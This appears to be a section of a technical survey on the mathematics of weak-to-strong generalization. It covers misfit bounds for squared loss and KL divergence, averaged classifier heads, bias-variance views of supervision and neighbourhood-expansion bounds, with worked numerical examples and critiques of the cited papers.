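The identity covers linear heads trained on unlimited weak labels. Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues covers any convex class of heads and a finite number $N$ of weak labels, at the price of a looser statement. It drops realizability and lets $\varepsilon$ be the ceiling's loss, the smallest true loss of any function in $F$. It also assumes that the outputs of all the functions involved stay within fixed limits. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the weakly labelled inputs,

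$$L(\hat f_s,f^*) \le L(f_w,f^*) - L(\hat f_s,f_w) + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\tfrac{C}{N}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\hat f_s$ is the student that best fits the sample of weak labels, and $C$ is a constant that grows with the complexity of the class of heads. The theorem does not specify the constant factors hidden by $O(\cdot)$.

The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term comes from replacing the target with a stand-in. Let $g^*$ be the function in $F$ closest to the target. It is realizable by definition, so the inequality for the realizable case holds with $g^*$ in place of $f^*$. What remains is to convert losses against $g^*$ into losses against $f^*$. The square roots of these losses behave like distances and obey the triangle inequality:

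$$\sqrt{L(f_w,g^*)} \le \sqrt{L(f_w,f^*)} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives $L(f_w,f^*) + \varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\,L(f_w,f^*)}$. For small $\varepsilon$, the product term is much the larger of the two additions, and it shrinks only with the square root of $\varepsilon$. Converting the student's loss adds another term of the same kind, and the total in the proof is

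$$2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\,L(f_w,f^*)} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\,L(f_s,g^*)}.$$

In the example that opened this section, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the total is about 1.58. The theorem therefore limits the student's loss to at most 0.34 − 0.64 + 1.58 = 1.28. The student's actual loss is 0.50, which is within the limit, but the limit also allows a loss more than three times the supervisor's.

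Some of this slack comes from the generality of the proof. For a linear head with unlimited weak labels, the exact identity leads to a tighter bound:

$$\text{gain} \ge \text{misfit} - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \text{misfit}}.$$

The square root remains in the bound, which the bottom row of the table attains exactly. A gain is certain only when the misfit is more than four times the ceiling's loss. For example, if the ceiling's loss is 0.01, a misfit of up to 0.04 can occur with no gain.

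The fourth roots come from the same squaring step. With $N$ weak labels, the student's misfit exceeds the smallest possible misfit by order $1/\sqrt{N}$. By the right-angle argument from the realizable proof, this excess also limits the squared distance between the trained student and the student that unlimited weak labels would produce. The distance is then of order $N^{-1/4}$, and it enters the bound through a product term that shrinks at the same rate. Halving that term takes 16 times as many weak labels. This rate is a worst case for general convex classes. Li and Cai prove that for ridge regression on fixed features the corresponding error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many labels halve it.

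### How large the added terms can be

Theorem 2 guarantees an improvement only if the misfit exceeds the sum of the added terms. The gain can never be larger than the supervisor's loss, so it must be small when the supervisor is fairly accurate. The added terms depend mostly on the student's features and the number of labels, and can easily exceed the largest possible gain.

The molecule experiments suggest that this happened on ESOL and FreeSolv, where subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error sometimes gave a negative number. The added terms must be at least as large as the student's measured error minus that number, so when the number is negative, they must exceed the student's entire error. For the ESOL supervisor with 96 features, the subtraction gave −0.89 and the student's error was 1.39, so the terms must total at least 2.28. For the FreeSolv supervisor with 32 features,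 the figures were −0.16 and 5.00, so the terms must total at least 5.16.

The negative values are uncertain, since only two of the five, both on ESOL, lie more than one standard deviation below zero across the three data splits. It is also unclear which premise failed, because the tables don't include the error of a MolBERT probe trained on true labels. That error would give an estimate of $\varepsilon$ and help to show whether the features can't express the target or there were too few weak labels.

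### Reversing the roles

Charikar and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the student had a worse representation than the teacher. Both used the artificial tasks described earlier, with linear heads on 16 frozen features.

In one experiment, the two models swapped roles, so the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer network. The representations made by adding noise to the true network were also swapped, so the supervisor got the lightly perturbed copy and the student got the heavily perturbed one. The plots of gain against misfit were mirror images of the originals, with the student now less accurate than its supervisor by an amount close to the misfit.

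The identity explains why the gain is close to the negative of the misfit when the supervisor has a nearly perfect representation. Such a supervisor gives nearly true labels, so $e_{\text{out}}$ is close to zero and the gain is close to $-\mathbb{E}[(f^*_{\text{out}})^2]$. The misfit is close to $\mathbb{E}[(f^*_{\text{out}})^2]$, since the student fails to fit only the part of the target that it can't represent. The table row with a weight of 0.5 is a small example, with a misfit of 0.25 and a gain of −0.25.

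The other experiment kept the two-layer network as the supervisor and the eight-layer network as the student, but cut the data used to train their representations from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The later stages still used 2,000 examples per task. The misfit again matched a loss in accuracy, as if the models had been swapped. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the simpler network learned the better representation from so little data, and that models should be called "weak" or "strong" based on the quality of their representations rather than their expressive power.

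This result comes from one pair of small networks trained with one random seed, so it doesn't show where the reversal would occur for a large pretrained model. It does show that the deeper network isn't always the better student, even when both networks learn from the same data.

### What "strong" has to mean

Burns and colleagues called the larger model of a pair "strong". In these theories, size matters only through its effect on the features. A student with a better ceiling than its supervisor can still end up worse than the supervisor, as in the example with a performance gap recovered of −178%. To improve on its supervisor, the student needs a feature space that contains nearly all of the target and leaves out a larger amount of the supervisor's error. Strength therefore depends on the task and the supervisor as well as the student. With the same features and the same target, the student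 in the table gains 1.44 with one supervisor and loses 0.25 with another.

Wu and colleagues give a related answer to the question in their title. They define a strong student as one whose features concentrate the task's signal in a few directions, so a model can be strong for one task and not for another. Their guarantee of a gain also assumes that both models can represent the whole target, which rules out the error that arises when the student cannot.

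A richer representation can therefore make a student better or worse. If the student in the example gains $x_3$ as a feature, it copies the supervisor's weight of 0.8. This lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.34 when the target is (2, 1, 0.5), but it made the student less accurate under the earlier target, (2, 1, 0). An additional independent feature helps a student trained on weak labels only when the supervisor's weight on it is closer to the correct weight than zero is.

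## Misfit for cross-entropy and other losses

Most of the tasks in Burns and colleagues' experiments are classification tasks, where a model outputs a probability for each class and training minimizes cross-entropy rather than squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the misfit inequality to this setting. Their inequality resembles the original, but it requires an unusual training objective and a class of heads that ordinary classifiers don't have.

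With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to class 1, and let $f^*(x)$ be the true probability. The KL divergence between two such probabilities is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(f,g)$ denotes the KL divergence averaged over the inputs, with $f$ as the first argument and $g$ as the second. The cross-entropy of a model $f$ on true labels equals $\mathrm{KL}(f^*,f)$ plus a term that depends only on the task, so the student's gain is the same whether we measure it in cross-entropy or in KL divergence.

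### Bregman divergences

Squared error and KL divergence both belong to the family of Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a strictly convex, differentiable function $\psi$:

$$D_\psi(x,y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \psi'(y)(x-y).$$

This is the height of $\psi$ at $x$ above the tangent line at $y$. It is zero when $x = y$ and positive otherwise. Choosing $\psi(x) = x^2$ gives $(x-y)^2$, and choosing $\psi(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ gives the KL divergence. In the second case, $\psi'(p)$ is the logit of $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For outputs with several components, the gradient replaces the derivative.

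Most Bregman divergences are not symmetric. For example, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.7\,\|\,0.9)$ is 0.154 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.9\,\|\,0.7)$ is 0.116. They still satisfy a version of the right-angle argument behind the squared-loss theorem. Let $W$ be a closed convex set, let $z$ be any point where the divergence is defined, and let $\hat z$ be the member of $W$ that minimizes $D_\psi(\hat z, z)$. Then every $x$ in $W$ satisfies the generalized Pythagorean inequality:

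$$D_\psi(x,z) \ge D_\psi(x,\hat z) + D_\psi(\hat z,z).$$

### The inequality for a convex class

Theorem 4.1 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju applies this inequality with the supervisor as $z$, the student as $\hat z$ and the target as $x$. It keeps realizability and convexity from the squared-loss theorem, though in classification convexity applies to the predicted probabilities. Its other two premises are:

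- Sequential consistency. If the divergence of a sequence of outputs from a fixed output shrinks to zero, the sequence converges to that output.
- Minimization. Training minimizes the average of $D_\psi(f(x), f_w(x))$ over the class, with the student's output in the first position.

Under these premises,

$$\mathbb{E}[D_\psi(f^*,f_s)] \le \mathbb{E}[D_\psi(f^*,f_w)] - \mathbb{E}[D_\psi(f_s,f_w)].$$

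Corollary 4.2 is the cross-entropy version. Sequential consistency holds automatically here because two probabilities must be close if their KL divergence is small. The student's cross-entropy on true labels is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit $\mathrm{KL}(f_s,f_w)$.

The corollary also requires all probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore does not cover a question with one certainly correct answer, although it allows a true probability of 0.999.

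### Why the student's output comes first

Ordinary classification training minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(f_w,f)$, with the weak label first, whereas the theorem requires the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(f,f_w)$. The names can be confusing because Mulgund and Pabbaraju call the minimizer of the reverse objective the "forward Bregman projection".

The reason for the reversal appears when we expand the supervisor's loss:

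$$\mathrm{KL}(f^*,f_w) = \mathrm{KL}(f^*,f_s) + \mathrm{KL}(f_s,f_w) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-f_s)(\operatorname{logit} f_s - \operatorname{logit} f_w)\big].$$

The gain is at least the misfit if the last term is zero or positive. Moving the student slightly towards the target changes the reverse KL at a rate equal to this term. The rate can't be negative because the student already has the lowest reverse KL in the class.

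Minimizing the forward KL guarantees a different inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*-f_s)\,\frac{f_s-f_w}{f_s(1-f_s)}\right] \ge 0.$$

When the student and the supervisor nearly agree, the fraction is close to the difference in logits, so the two objectives lead to nearly the same result. When they disagree more, the forward condition can hold even though the term in the expansion is negative.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the same guarantee for reverse KL. They argue that a version for forward KL may need an extra assumption, because its proof leaves a remainder term whose sign is unknown.

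Forward KL does keep part of the guarantee, though. If the class is convex and contains the target, the minimum of the forward KL satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f^*f_w}{f_s} + \frac{(1-f^*)(1-f_w)}{1-f_s}\right] \le 1,$$

which is the forward condition rearranged. Since $\ln u \ge 1 - 1/u$ for any positive $u$, the gain is at least 1 minus the left-hand side, so it can't be negative. Under these premises, neither objective makes the student worse than its supervisor on average. The advantage of reverse KL is that it also guarantees a gain as large as the misfit.

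### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the true probability of class 1 is 0.7 for both. The supervisor outputs 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The student's features are the same for both inputs, so it must give them the same probability, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Its function class is therefore convex and contains the target.

Reverse KL leads the student to average the supervisor's logits, 2.197 and 0.405. Their average is 1.301, which corresponds to a probability of 0.786. Forward KL leads the student to average the supervisor's probabilities, which gives 0.75.

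| Model | Outputs | Average KL divergence from the truth | Gain | Misfit in the loss used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.0876 | | |
| Student trained with reverse KL | 0.786, 0.786 | 0.0203 | 0.0674 | 0.0674 |
| Student trained with forward KL | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.0064 | 0.0812 | 0.0633 |

The reverse-KL student's gain equals its misfit, as the theorem allows (the divergences in the table differ by 0.0673 only because of rounding). The forward-KL student has no such guarantee but is closer to the truth, so a guarantee for one method doesn't show that it is better than another.

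In this example, the forward-KL student is better when the true probability is below about 0.768, and the reverse-KL student is better above that. The reverse-KL student's gain is 0.0674 whatever the true probability is, while the forward-KL student's gain falls steadily as the true probability rises, from 0.223 near 0 to 0.020 near 1. At a true probability of 0.8, the forward-KL student's gain is 0.0610, less than its misfit of 0.0633, so the misfit inequality fails for it.

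Averaging logits gives more weight to confident labels. Yao and colleagues consider this an advantage because they expect a supervisor's confident predictions to be more reliable than the small probabilities it gives to other classes. They also warn that reverse KL could amplify extreme noise. If the supervisor in the example output 0.999 instead of 0.9, the reverse-KL student would output 0.975, with a divergence from the truth of 0.51. The forward-KL student would output 0.80, with a divergence of 0.03. Both would still improve on the supervisor, whose average divergence would be 0.74.

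### Logistic heads and averages of heads

A standard two-class head computes a weighted sum of the features, called the logit, and passes it through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. These logistic heads don't form a convex class. For example, suppose one head's output rises steeply from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as a single feature increases, and another head outputs 0.5 everywhere. Their average levels off at 0.25 and 0.75. No logistic head does this, since its output either stays constant or approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes.

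This limits Corollary 4.2 considerably by excluding the usual linear probe. Yao and colleagues write that the convexity assumption covers linear functions and connect it with fine-tuning only the last layer. That is correct for linear outputs in regression, but in classification the assumption applies to the probabilities.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore change the student's output to a weighted average of the probabilities from $k$ logistic heads. They train the heads on the same frozen features, together with the weights, which are positive and sum to 1. Such averages can approximate any function in the convex hull of the set of all logistic heads.

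Their Theorem 4.3 still assumes realizability, but instead of convexity it requires the heads' probabilities not to get too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on large weights can enforce. If the student's reverse KL is close enough to the lowest that $k$ heads can achieve, the gain is at least the misfit minus an error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. With $c$ classes, the error term is of order $\sqrt{c/k}$.

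Suppose the best function in the full convex class is a weighted average of a very large number of heads. The proof draws $k$ of these heads at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and averages them equally. The expected misfit of this average exceeds the best function's by a term of order $1/k$, so some choice of $k$ heads does at least this well. A misfit this close to the minimum puts the student's probabilities within order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best function's, and this distance produces the error term.

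The constants in the proof's error term can be large. If the heads' probabilities can range from 0.1 to 0.9, the error term for two classes and 100 heads can be as large as 2.3, whereas a model that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Reducing the error term to 0.01 would take about 5 million heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju say that their experimental results are much tighter than the theorem suggests, and they ask whether a better proof could reduce the term.

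Ordinary training of a single logistic head also satisfies a misfit relation if we measure the models' errors differently. The head's logits form a linear class, even though its probabilities don't form a convex one. The forward KL is itself a Bregman divergence between logits, with the student's logit in the first position, so Theorem 4.1 applies to it. With no penalty, a realizable target and a student that reaches the minimum, the result is an equality:

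$$\mathrm{KL}(f_w,f^*) - \mathrm{KL}(f_s,f^*) = \mathrm{KL}(f_w,f_s).$$

In the two-input example, this is 0.0695 − 0.0062 = 0.0633. But these errors have the truth in the second position, whereas cross-entropy on true labels has it in the first, so the equality doesn't guarantee that the student's ordinary test loss is lower than its supervisor's.

### Experiments with averaged heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first adapted Charikar and colleagues' artificial tasks to classification. They kept the two-layer supervisor and the eight-layer student, replaced the linear targets with logistic ones, and trained students with 100 averaged heads. The gain was close to the misfit with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes, although the relation was noisier with 100.

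In the text experiments, the supervisor was a linear probe on gpt2, the smallest GPT-2 model. The students used features from gpt2-medium, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl. The four datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (questions that require common sense about a passage) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). Mulgund and Pabbaraju split each training set in half, as Burns and colleagues had. They trained 100 averaged heads on the weak labels, using reverse KL and a penalty on the weights, and repeated the student's training from 10 random starting points.

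All the students had a lower test loss than their supervisor. On each dataset, the misfit grew from gpt2-medium to gpt2-large to gpt2-xl, while the test loss fell. Accuracy never fell as model size increased on SciQ, CosmosQA or Amazon Polarity, although the theorem does not cover accuracy.

The image experiments used AlexNet as the supervisor and averaged heads on the DINO versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 as the students. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Again, the student with the larger misfit had the lower test loss and the higher accuracy. With only two or three students per dataset, these trends can't show that misfit correlates with the gain among students of similar quality.

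On ImageNet, the ViT-B/8 student exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of networks using forward cross-entropy and a single head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju changed both the loss and the number of heads, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. They leave a proper comparison of the two methods to future work.

To test the role of $k$, they trained the largest student for each dataset with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. The difference between misfit and gain shrank as $k$ grew on every dataset except ImageNet, with most of the decrease at the smaller values of $k$. They suspect that ImageNet has too many classes for these values of $k$. With 100 heads, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for 1,000.

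In the text and image experiments, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that realizability had failed, and found that the students had a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. They then measured the supervisor's and the student's losses against the predictions of the best strong model, the one trained on true labels, instead of the true labels. This makes the target realizable by construction. The gain and the misfit then agreed much more closely.

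This result supports their diagnosis, but the student's gain now means moving closer to the strong model's best predictions, including that model's errors. Someone with only weak labels couldn't make this correction, because it requires a strong model trained on true labels. The student's gain on the true labels is still smaller than the misfit, so the raw misfit overstates the improvement for these models, as it did for Charikar and colleagues' probes on molecules.

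### Limits on the gain and on calibration

In their paper on the capabilities and limitations of weak-to-strong generalization, Yao and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, the student's loss can't be lower or higher than its supervisor's by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(f_w,f_s)}$. Both limits apply to any student, whatever its model class or training. The constant depends on $\gamma$, the smallest probability that the models output. Their reverse-KL paper lowers the constant in the limit on improvement to $\sqrt{2}/\gamma$ and proves that this limit holds with the KL divergence in either direction.

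In their experiments $\gamma$ is 0.001, so the constant is about 1,414. With such outputs, no model's KL divergence from the truth can exceed 6.9, so the bound is informative only when the misfit is below about 0.00002. At these values, the bound is too loose to show that the training objective limits the student's performance.

Yao and colleagues also study calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. They state that the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most

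$$2\sqrt{1-\exp(-\mathrm{KL}(f_w,f_s))}.$$

The stated limit doesn't hold for calibration error as the paper defines it. Suppose half of the inputs certainly belong to class 1 and the other half certainly don't. A supervisor that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. A student that outputs 0.51 for the first half and 0.49 for the second has a calibration error of 0.98 on the paper's scale of 0 to 2, because every input it gives 0.51 belongs to class 1. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.0002, which gives a limit of 0.03. The proof replaces calibration error with the average distance between each input's predicted and true probabilities, and the limit is valid for that quantity.

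Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred for its harmlessness. Larger models tended to have larger calibration errors. When the smallest model in each family supervised the others, training the students for more passes over the data lowered both their accuracy and their calibration error. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the weak labels. Copying the supervisor exactly would have given GPT-2-XL the same accuracy, so it must also have made new errors on the test inputs.

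### Reverse and forward losses in practice

Yao and colleagues compared the loss functions on two preference tasks, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Each task had 4,000 examples for training on true labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. They paired four sizes of GPT-2 in every weaker-to-stronger combination, which gave 12 settings across the two tasks. They trained each student for one pass over the data and averaged test accuracy over three random seeds.

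Reverse KL led to higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 comparisons. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the standard version in 10. Four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, showed a similar trend. On the harmlessness task, reverse cross-entropy also did better when Yao and colleagues added the term that Burns and colleagues had used to make students more confident.

These results favour the reverse losses on two tasks, but they don't confirm the theorem. The models output probabilities through a single sigmoid, so their class wasn't convex. In 2 of the 12 settings, students trained with the reverse losses did worse than their supervisor. The experiments also measured accuracy, while the theorem concerns loss. In the two-input example, the supervisor and both students choose class 1 for both inputs, so all three are right 70% of the time despite their different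 losses.

The difference between accuracy and loss matters most for reverse cross-entropy, which is the reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's output. Minimizing it favors confident predictions. In the two-input example, this would push the student's probability towards 1, so the student's cross-entropy on the true labels would grow without limit while its accuracy stayed at 70%.

Yao and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for finite data and a target that the student can't represent exactly. This version adds an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence between the target and the strong model trained on true labels, and further errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ weak labels, faster than the $1/n^{1/4}$ in Charikar and colleagues' theorem for squared loss. The proof of the corresponding regression theorem, in the paper on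 capabilities and limitations, has a gap. It bounds the integral of a log ratio, then applies the same bound to the integral of that log ratio times another function. This doesn't follow, because positive and negative values that cancel in the first integral may not cancel in the second.

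## When disagreement with the supervisor is a correction

If the student's class is convex and contains the target, exact training guarantees a gain at least as large as the misfit. Charikar and colleagues remark in an appendix that classification may differ, because the kind of disagreement can matter there as well as the amount. They point to Burns and colleagues' comparison of random errors with errors that the student can easily reproduce.

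When there are only two classes and the student and supervisor choose different ones, exactly one of them is right. Each disagreement is therefore either a correction or a new mistake, so

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = \text{corrections} - \text{new mistakes} = \text{disagreement} - 2\times\text{new mistakes}.$$

A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 12% of inputs could be 12 points more accurate than the supervisor or 12 points less. Without convexity, there must be some other reason to expect the student to make few new mistakes. In one theory, the reason is how errors vary between supervisors, and in another, it is how errors are spread over similar inputs.

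### Averaging over possible supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, treat the supervisor as random, since different training data would have produced a different one. For any trained student, consider all the supervisors that could have led to it, weighted by their probability. Their average output is the "posterior mean" supervisor:

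$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[f_w(x)\mid f_s].$$

For squared loss, expanding the supervisor's loss as in the proof of the misfit theorem, and then averaging over supervisors and students as well as inputs, gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-f_s)(m-f_s)\big].$$

Convexity and realizability ensured that the last term could only help. Xu and colleagues leave its sign open and limit its size instead:

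$$\text{gain} \ge \text{misfit} - 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_s)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(m-f_s)^2]}.$$

If the student equals $m$, the subtracted term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. They prove similar inequalities for every Bregman divergence, with the arguments in either order. None of the inequalities requires a convex class, a realizable target or exact minimization.

The equality is a bias-variance decomposition. Among the supervisors that could have led to a given student, the average squared error is the squared error of their mean $m$ plus the variance around $m$. A student equal to $m$ has only the first part, so it keeps the errors these supervisors share and removes those that vary between them. The variance doesn't depend on the target, so the student's squared error is lower than its supervisor's by the same average amount for every possible target, including wrong ones.

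Suppose three supervisors estimate ages, and each is wrong by +3 or −3 years with equal probability, independently of the others. Each has an average squared error of 9. The average of their three estimates is off by 3 years a quarter of the time and by 1 year otherwise, so its average squared error is 3, a third of each supervisor's. The table compares this with two cases in which the supervisors share an error.

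| Supervisors' errors | Loss of one supervisor | Loss of the average | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, +3 or −3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Independent, +3 or −3, plus 2 years for all three | 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| The same +3 or −3 for all three | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The three supervisors are interchangeable, so a student that outputs their average is outputting the posterior mean. The first two rows have the same misfit and the same gain, but the shared error of 2 years adds 4 to the student's loss. Adding supervisors would shrink the loss from independent errors towards zero and leave the 4 unchanged. Charikar and colleagues suggest combining several weak models, and compare this to an AI that learns from many people while discarding each one's flaws, but averaging would not discard a flaw that everyone shares.

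### Averaging with only one supervisor

A student normally sees the labels of one supervisor. It can match an average over several supervisors only if its training loses some of the information that distinguishes them. If each student could come from only one supervisor, the average $m$ would be that supervisor, and a student that matched $m$ would be copying its supervisor.

In the three-feature example, information is lost because the student has no access to $x_3$. The supervisors (1.6, 1.3, 0.8) and (1.6, 1.3, −0.8) both produce the student (1.6, 1.3, 0), which is their average if the two are equally likely. For the target (2, 1, 0.5), which the student can't represent, the gains were −0.16 and 1.44. They average 0.64, which equals the misfit. The guarantee therefore holds without realizability, but only on average, since the student trained on the first supervisor is worse than that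 supervisor.

The example also depends heavily on the premise that the two are equally likely. Supervisors trained on this target would tend to have weights on $x_3$ near the correct value of 0.5. If the possible weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior mean would be (1.6, 1.3, 0.5), the student would not match it, and the gain would be −0.16 either way. In this example, the theory replaces realizability with the premise that whatever the student drops from its supervisor averages to zero.

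Xu and colleagues study a supervisor that is a linear function of $d$ inputs, with random weights that have variance $B$ around a fixed mean. The student has a very wide layer of random, fixed features and a head trained by ridge regression on $n$ weak labels, with $n$ less than $d$. They prove that as the layer's width, $n$ and $d$ grow and $n/d$ approaches a constant $\gamma$, the student approaches the posterior mean, and both the misfit and the gain approach $B(1-\gamma)$. They conclude that a larger student makes a gain easier to observe, but not necessarily larger.

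This student fails to copy because it has too few weak labels to determine all of the supervisor's weights. But the assumptions also make the labels almost uncorrelated with any fixed target when $d$ is large. The mean weights have bounded length, so their share of the supervisor's output vanishes as $d$ grows, and the rest is random variation with variance $B$. Training on fewer labels therefore increases the gain, and a student that ignored them and always output zero would gain $B$, more than any trained student. The result shows that the condition can hold, but not that it holds when the labels are informative about the target.

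To test the idea on language models, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a weak model on separate parts of the data and combined their predictions into one set of labels. They fine-tuned all the weights of their students, which came from the GPT-2 and Qwen families. On Amazon reviews, students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than those trained on a single supervisor's labels, mainly because their variance was lower.

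This confirms that averaging supervisors helps, but not that a student with only one supervisor approaches the average by itself. Bias also made up most of the students' loss, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. Under squared loss, a student that matched the posterior mean would have the same average output as its supervisor, and so the same bias. The mechanism therefore can't explain why a student would have less bias than its supervisor.

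### Confident predictions

For classification, Xu and colleagues rewrite their inequality using cross-entropy. The guaranteed gain becomes the reverse cross-entropy between the two models, minus the entropy of the student's predictions, minus a residual. Because the formula subtracts entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, they infer that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors.

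This doesn't follow, because the other terms also change with the student's predictions. In the earlier two-input example, with a true probability of 0.7, raising the student's output from 0.786 to 0.95 lowers its entropy from 0.52 to 0.20 and raises the misfit from 0.067 to 0.175. The student's divergence from the truth also rises, from 0.020 to 0.324, which is nearly four times the supervisor's. The extra disagreement is therefore error, and the larger residual accounts for it.

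The experimental results are also mixed. Xu and colleagues compared training losses for six pairs of models on a harmlessness task and a helpfulness task. They tested reverse cross-entropy and the term that Burns and colleagues added to make students more confident. Each led to higher accuracy than plain cross-entropy for all six pairs on helpfulness, but for only one of six on harmlessness. Helpfulness was much harder, with accuracies of 66% to 71%, compared with 92% to 97% on harmlessness. In every comparison, the best result, once in a tie, came from one of two losses that combine forward and reverse cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues proposed one of these, which uses the reverse loss only for the labels about which the supervisor is least confident.

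### Robustness between neighbours

Lang and colleagues keep the supervisor fixed and ask where it makes errors. Their theory starts by giving each input a neighbourhood, such as the paraphrases of a review. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same label. A weaker version allows a small fraction $\eta$ of neighbours to get a different label.

The other ingredient is expansion, which requires large sets of inputs in one region to have many neighbours in another. A region $B$ expands to a region $A$ at rate $c$ if

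$$P(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B)$$

for every relevant set $U$ that makes up more than a fraction $q$ of $B$, where $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contains all the neighbours of inputs in $U$. To study one true class, let $B$ be the inputs that the supervisor labels correctly and $A$ the ones it labels wrongly. The relevant sets are those on which some available student is both correct and robust.

If a student is right and robust on $U$, it also correctly labels all neighbours of $U$ in that class. Expansion guarantees that the supervisor mislabelled some of these neighbours, so the student corrects those mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

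For example, suppose a class has ten equally likely inputs in two groups of five, and all inputs in a group are neighbours. A fully robust student must give each group a single label, and training picks the labels that disagree least with the supervisor.

| Supervisor's mistakes | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
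| Three in one group, none in the other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In the first row, copying one of the supervisor's mistakes would force the student to get four other inputs wrong. In the second, the supervisor's mistakes are a majority in their group, so the student extends them to the other two inputs. The disagreement is 0.2 in both cases, but it is all corrections in the first and all new mistakes in the second. Expansion holds at a rate of 1 in the first case but fails in the second, because a student that is right only about the other group reaches none of the supervisor's mistakes.

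Lang and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate within the class. For a fully robust student that fits the weak labels well enough, and for small enough $q$,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

The student is guaranteed to improve on its supervisor if the disagreement is less than $\tfrac{3}{2}c\alpha$. In the first row of the table, the bound is 0.1, and the paper's sharper version gives the correct value of 0. If the student is not robust on a share $p$ of inputs, the bound rises by $2\alpha p/(1-2\alpha)$.

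More disagreement raises this bound, whereas in the misfit theorem it raises the guaranteed gain. Expansion already requires a robust student to disagree with some of the supervisor's mistakes, so any further disagreement may consist of new mistakes by the student.

The same reasoning applies to inputs the supervisor doesn't label. If the student is wrong and robust on such an input, it also gives the wrong label to the input's neighbours. Where the supervisor labelled those neighbours correctly, the student then disagrees with the training labels. A student that fits its labels well can't disagree with them often, so it must also be right about most unlabelled inputs, which is called coverage expansion. The student would correctly label an unlabelled input added to either group in the first row of the table.

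### A check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their conditions on film reviews from IMDb. The supervisor was their "incredible" and "horrible" rule, which covers 6% of reviews, and the students were linear probes on SentenceBERT.

Lang and colleagues used language models to generate neighbours. For example, one model paraphrased a negative review to remove the word "incredible", and GPT-4 then rewrote the paraphrase to include "horrible", which produced a correctly labelled neighbour. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases whose class seemed to have changed. They then trained five students on different subsets of the data and recorded the lowest expansion they found. The last three columns below use the worst of the five runs.

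| True class of covered reviews | Supervisor's error | Measured expansion | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bound correctly predicted an improvement on negative reviews and correctly gave no guarantee for positive ones. On reviews that the rule didn't cover, the students' worst error was 0.16 for negative reviews, against a bound of 0.37, and 0.29 for positive ones, against a bound of 0.33. The students, trained only on the rule's labels, averaged 81.8% accuracy over all reviews, compared with 89.4% for a probe trained on true labels.

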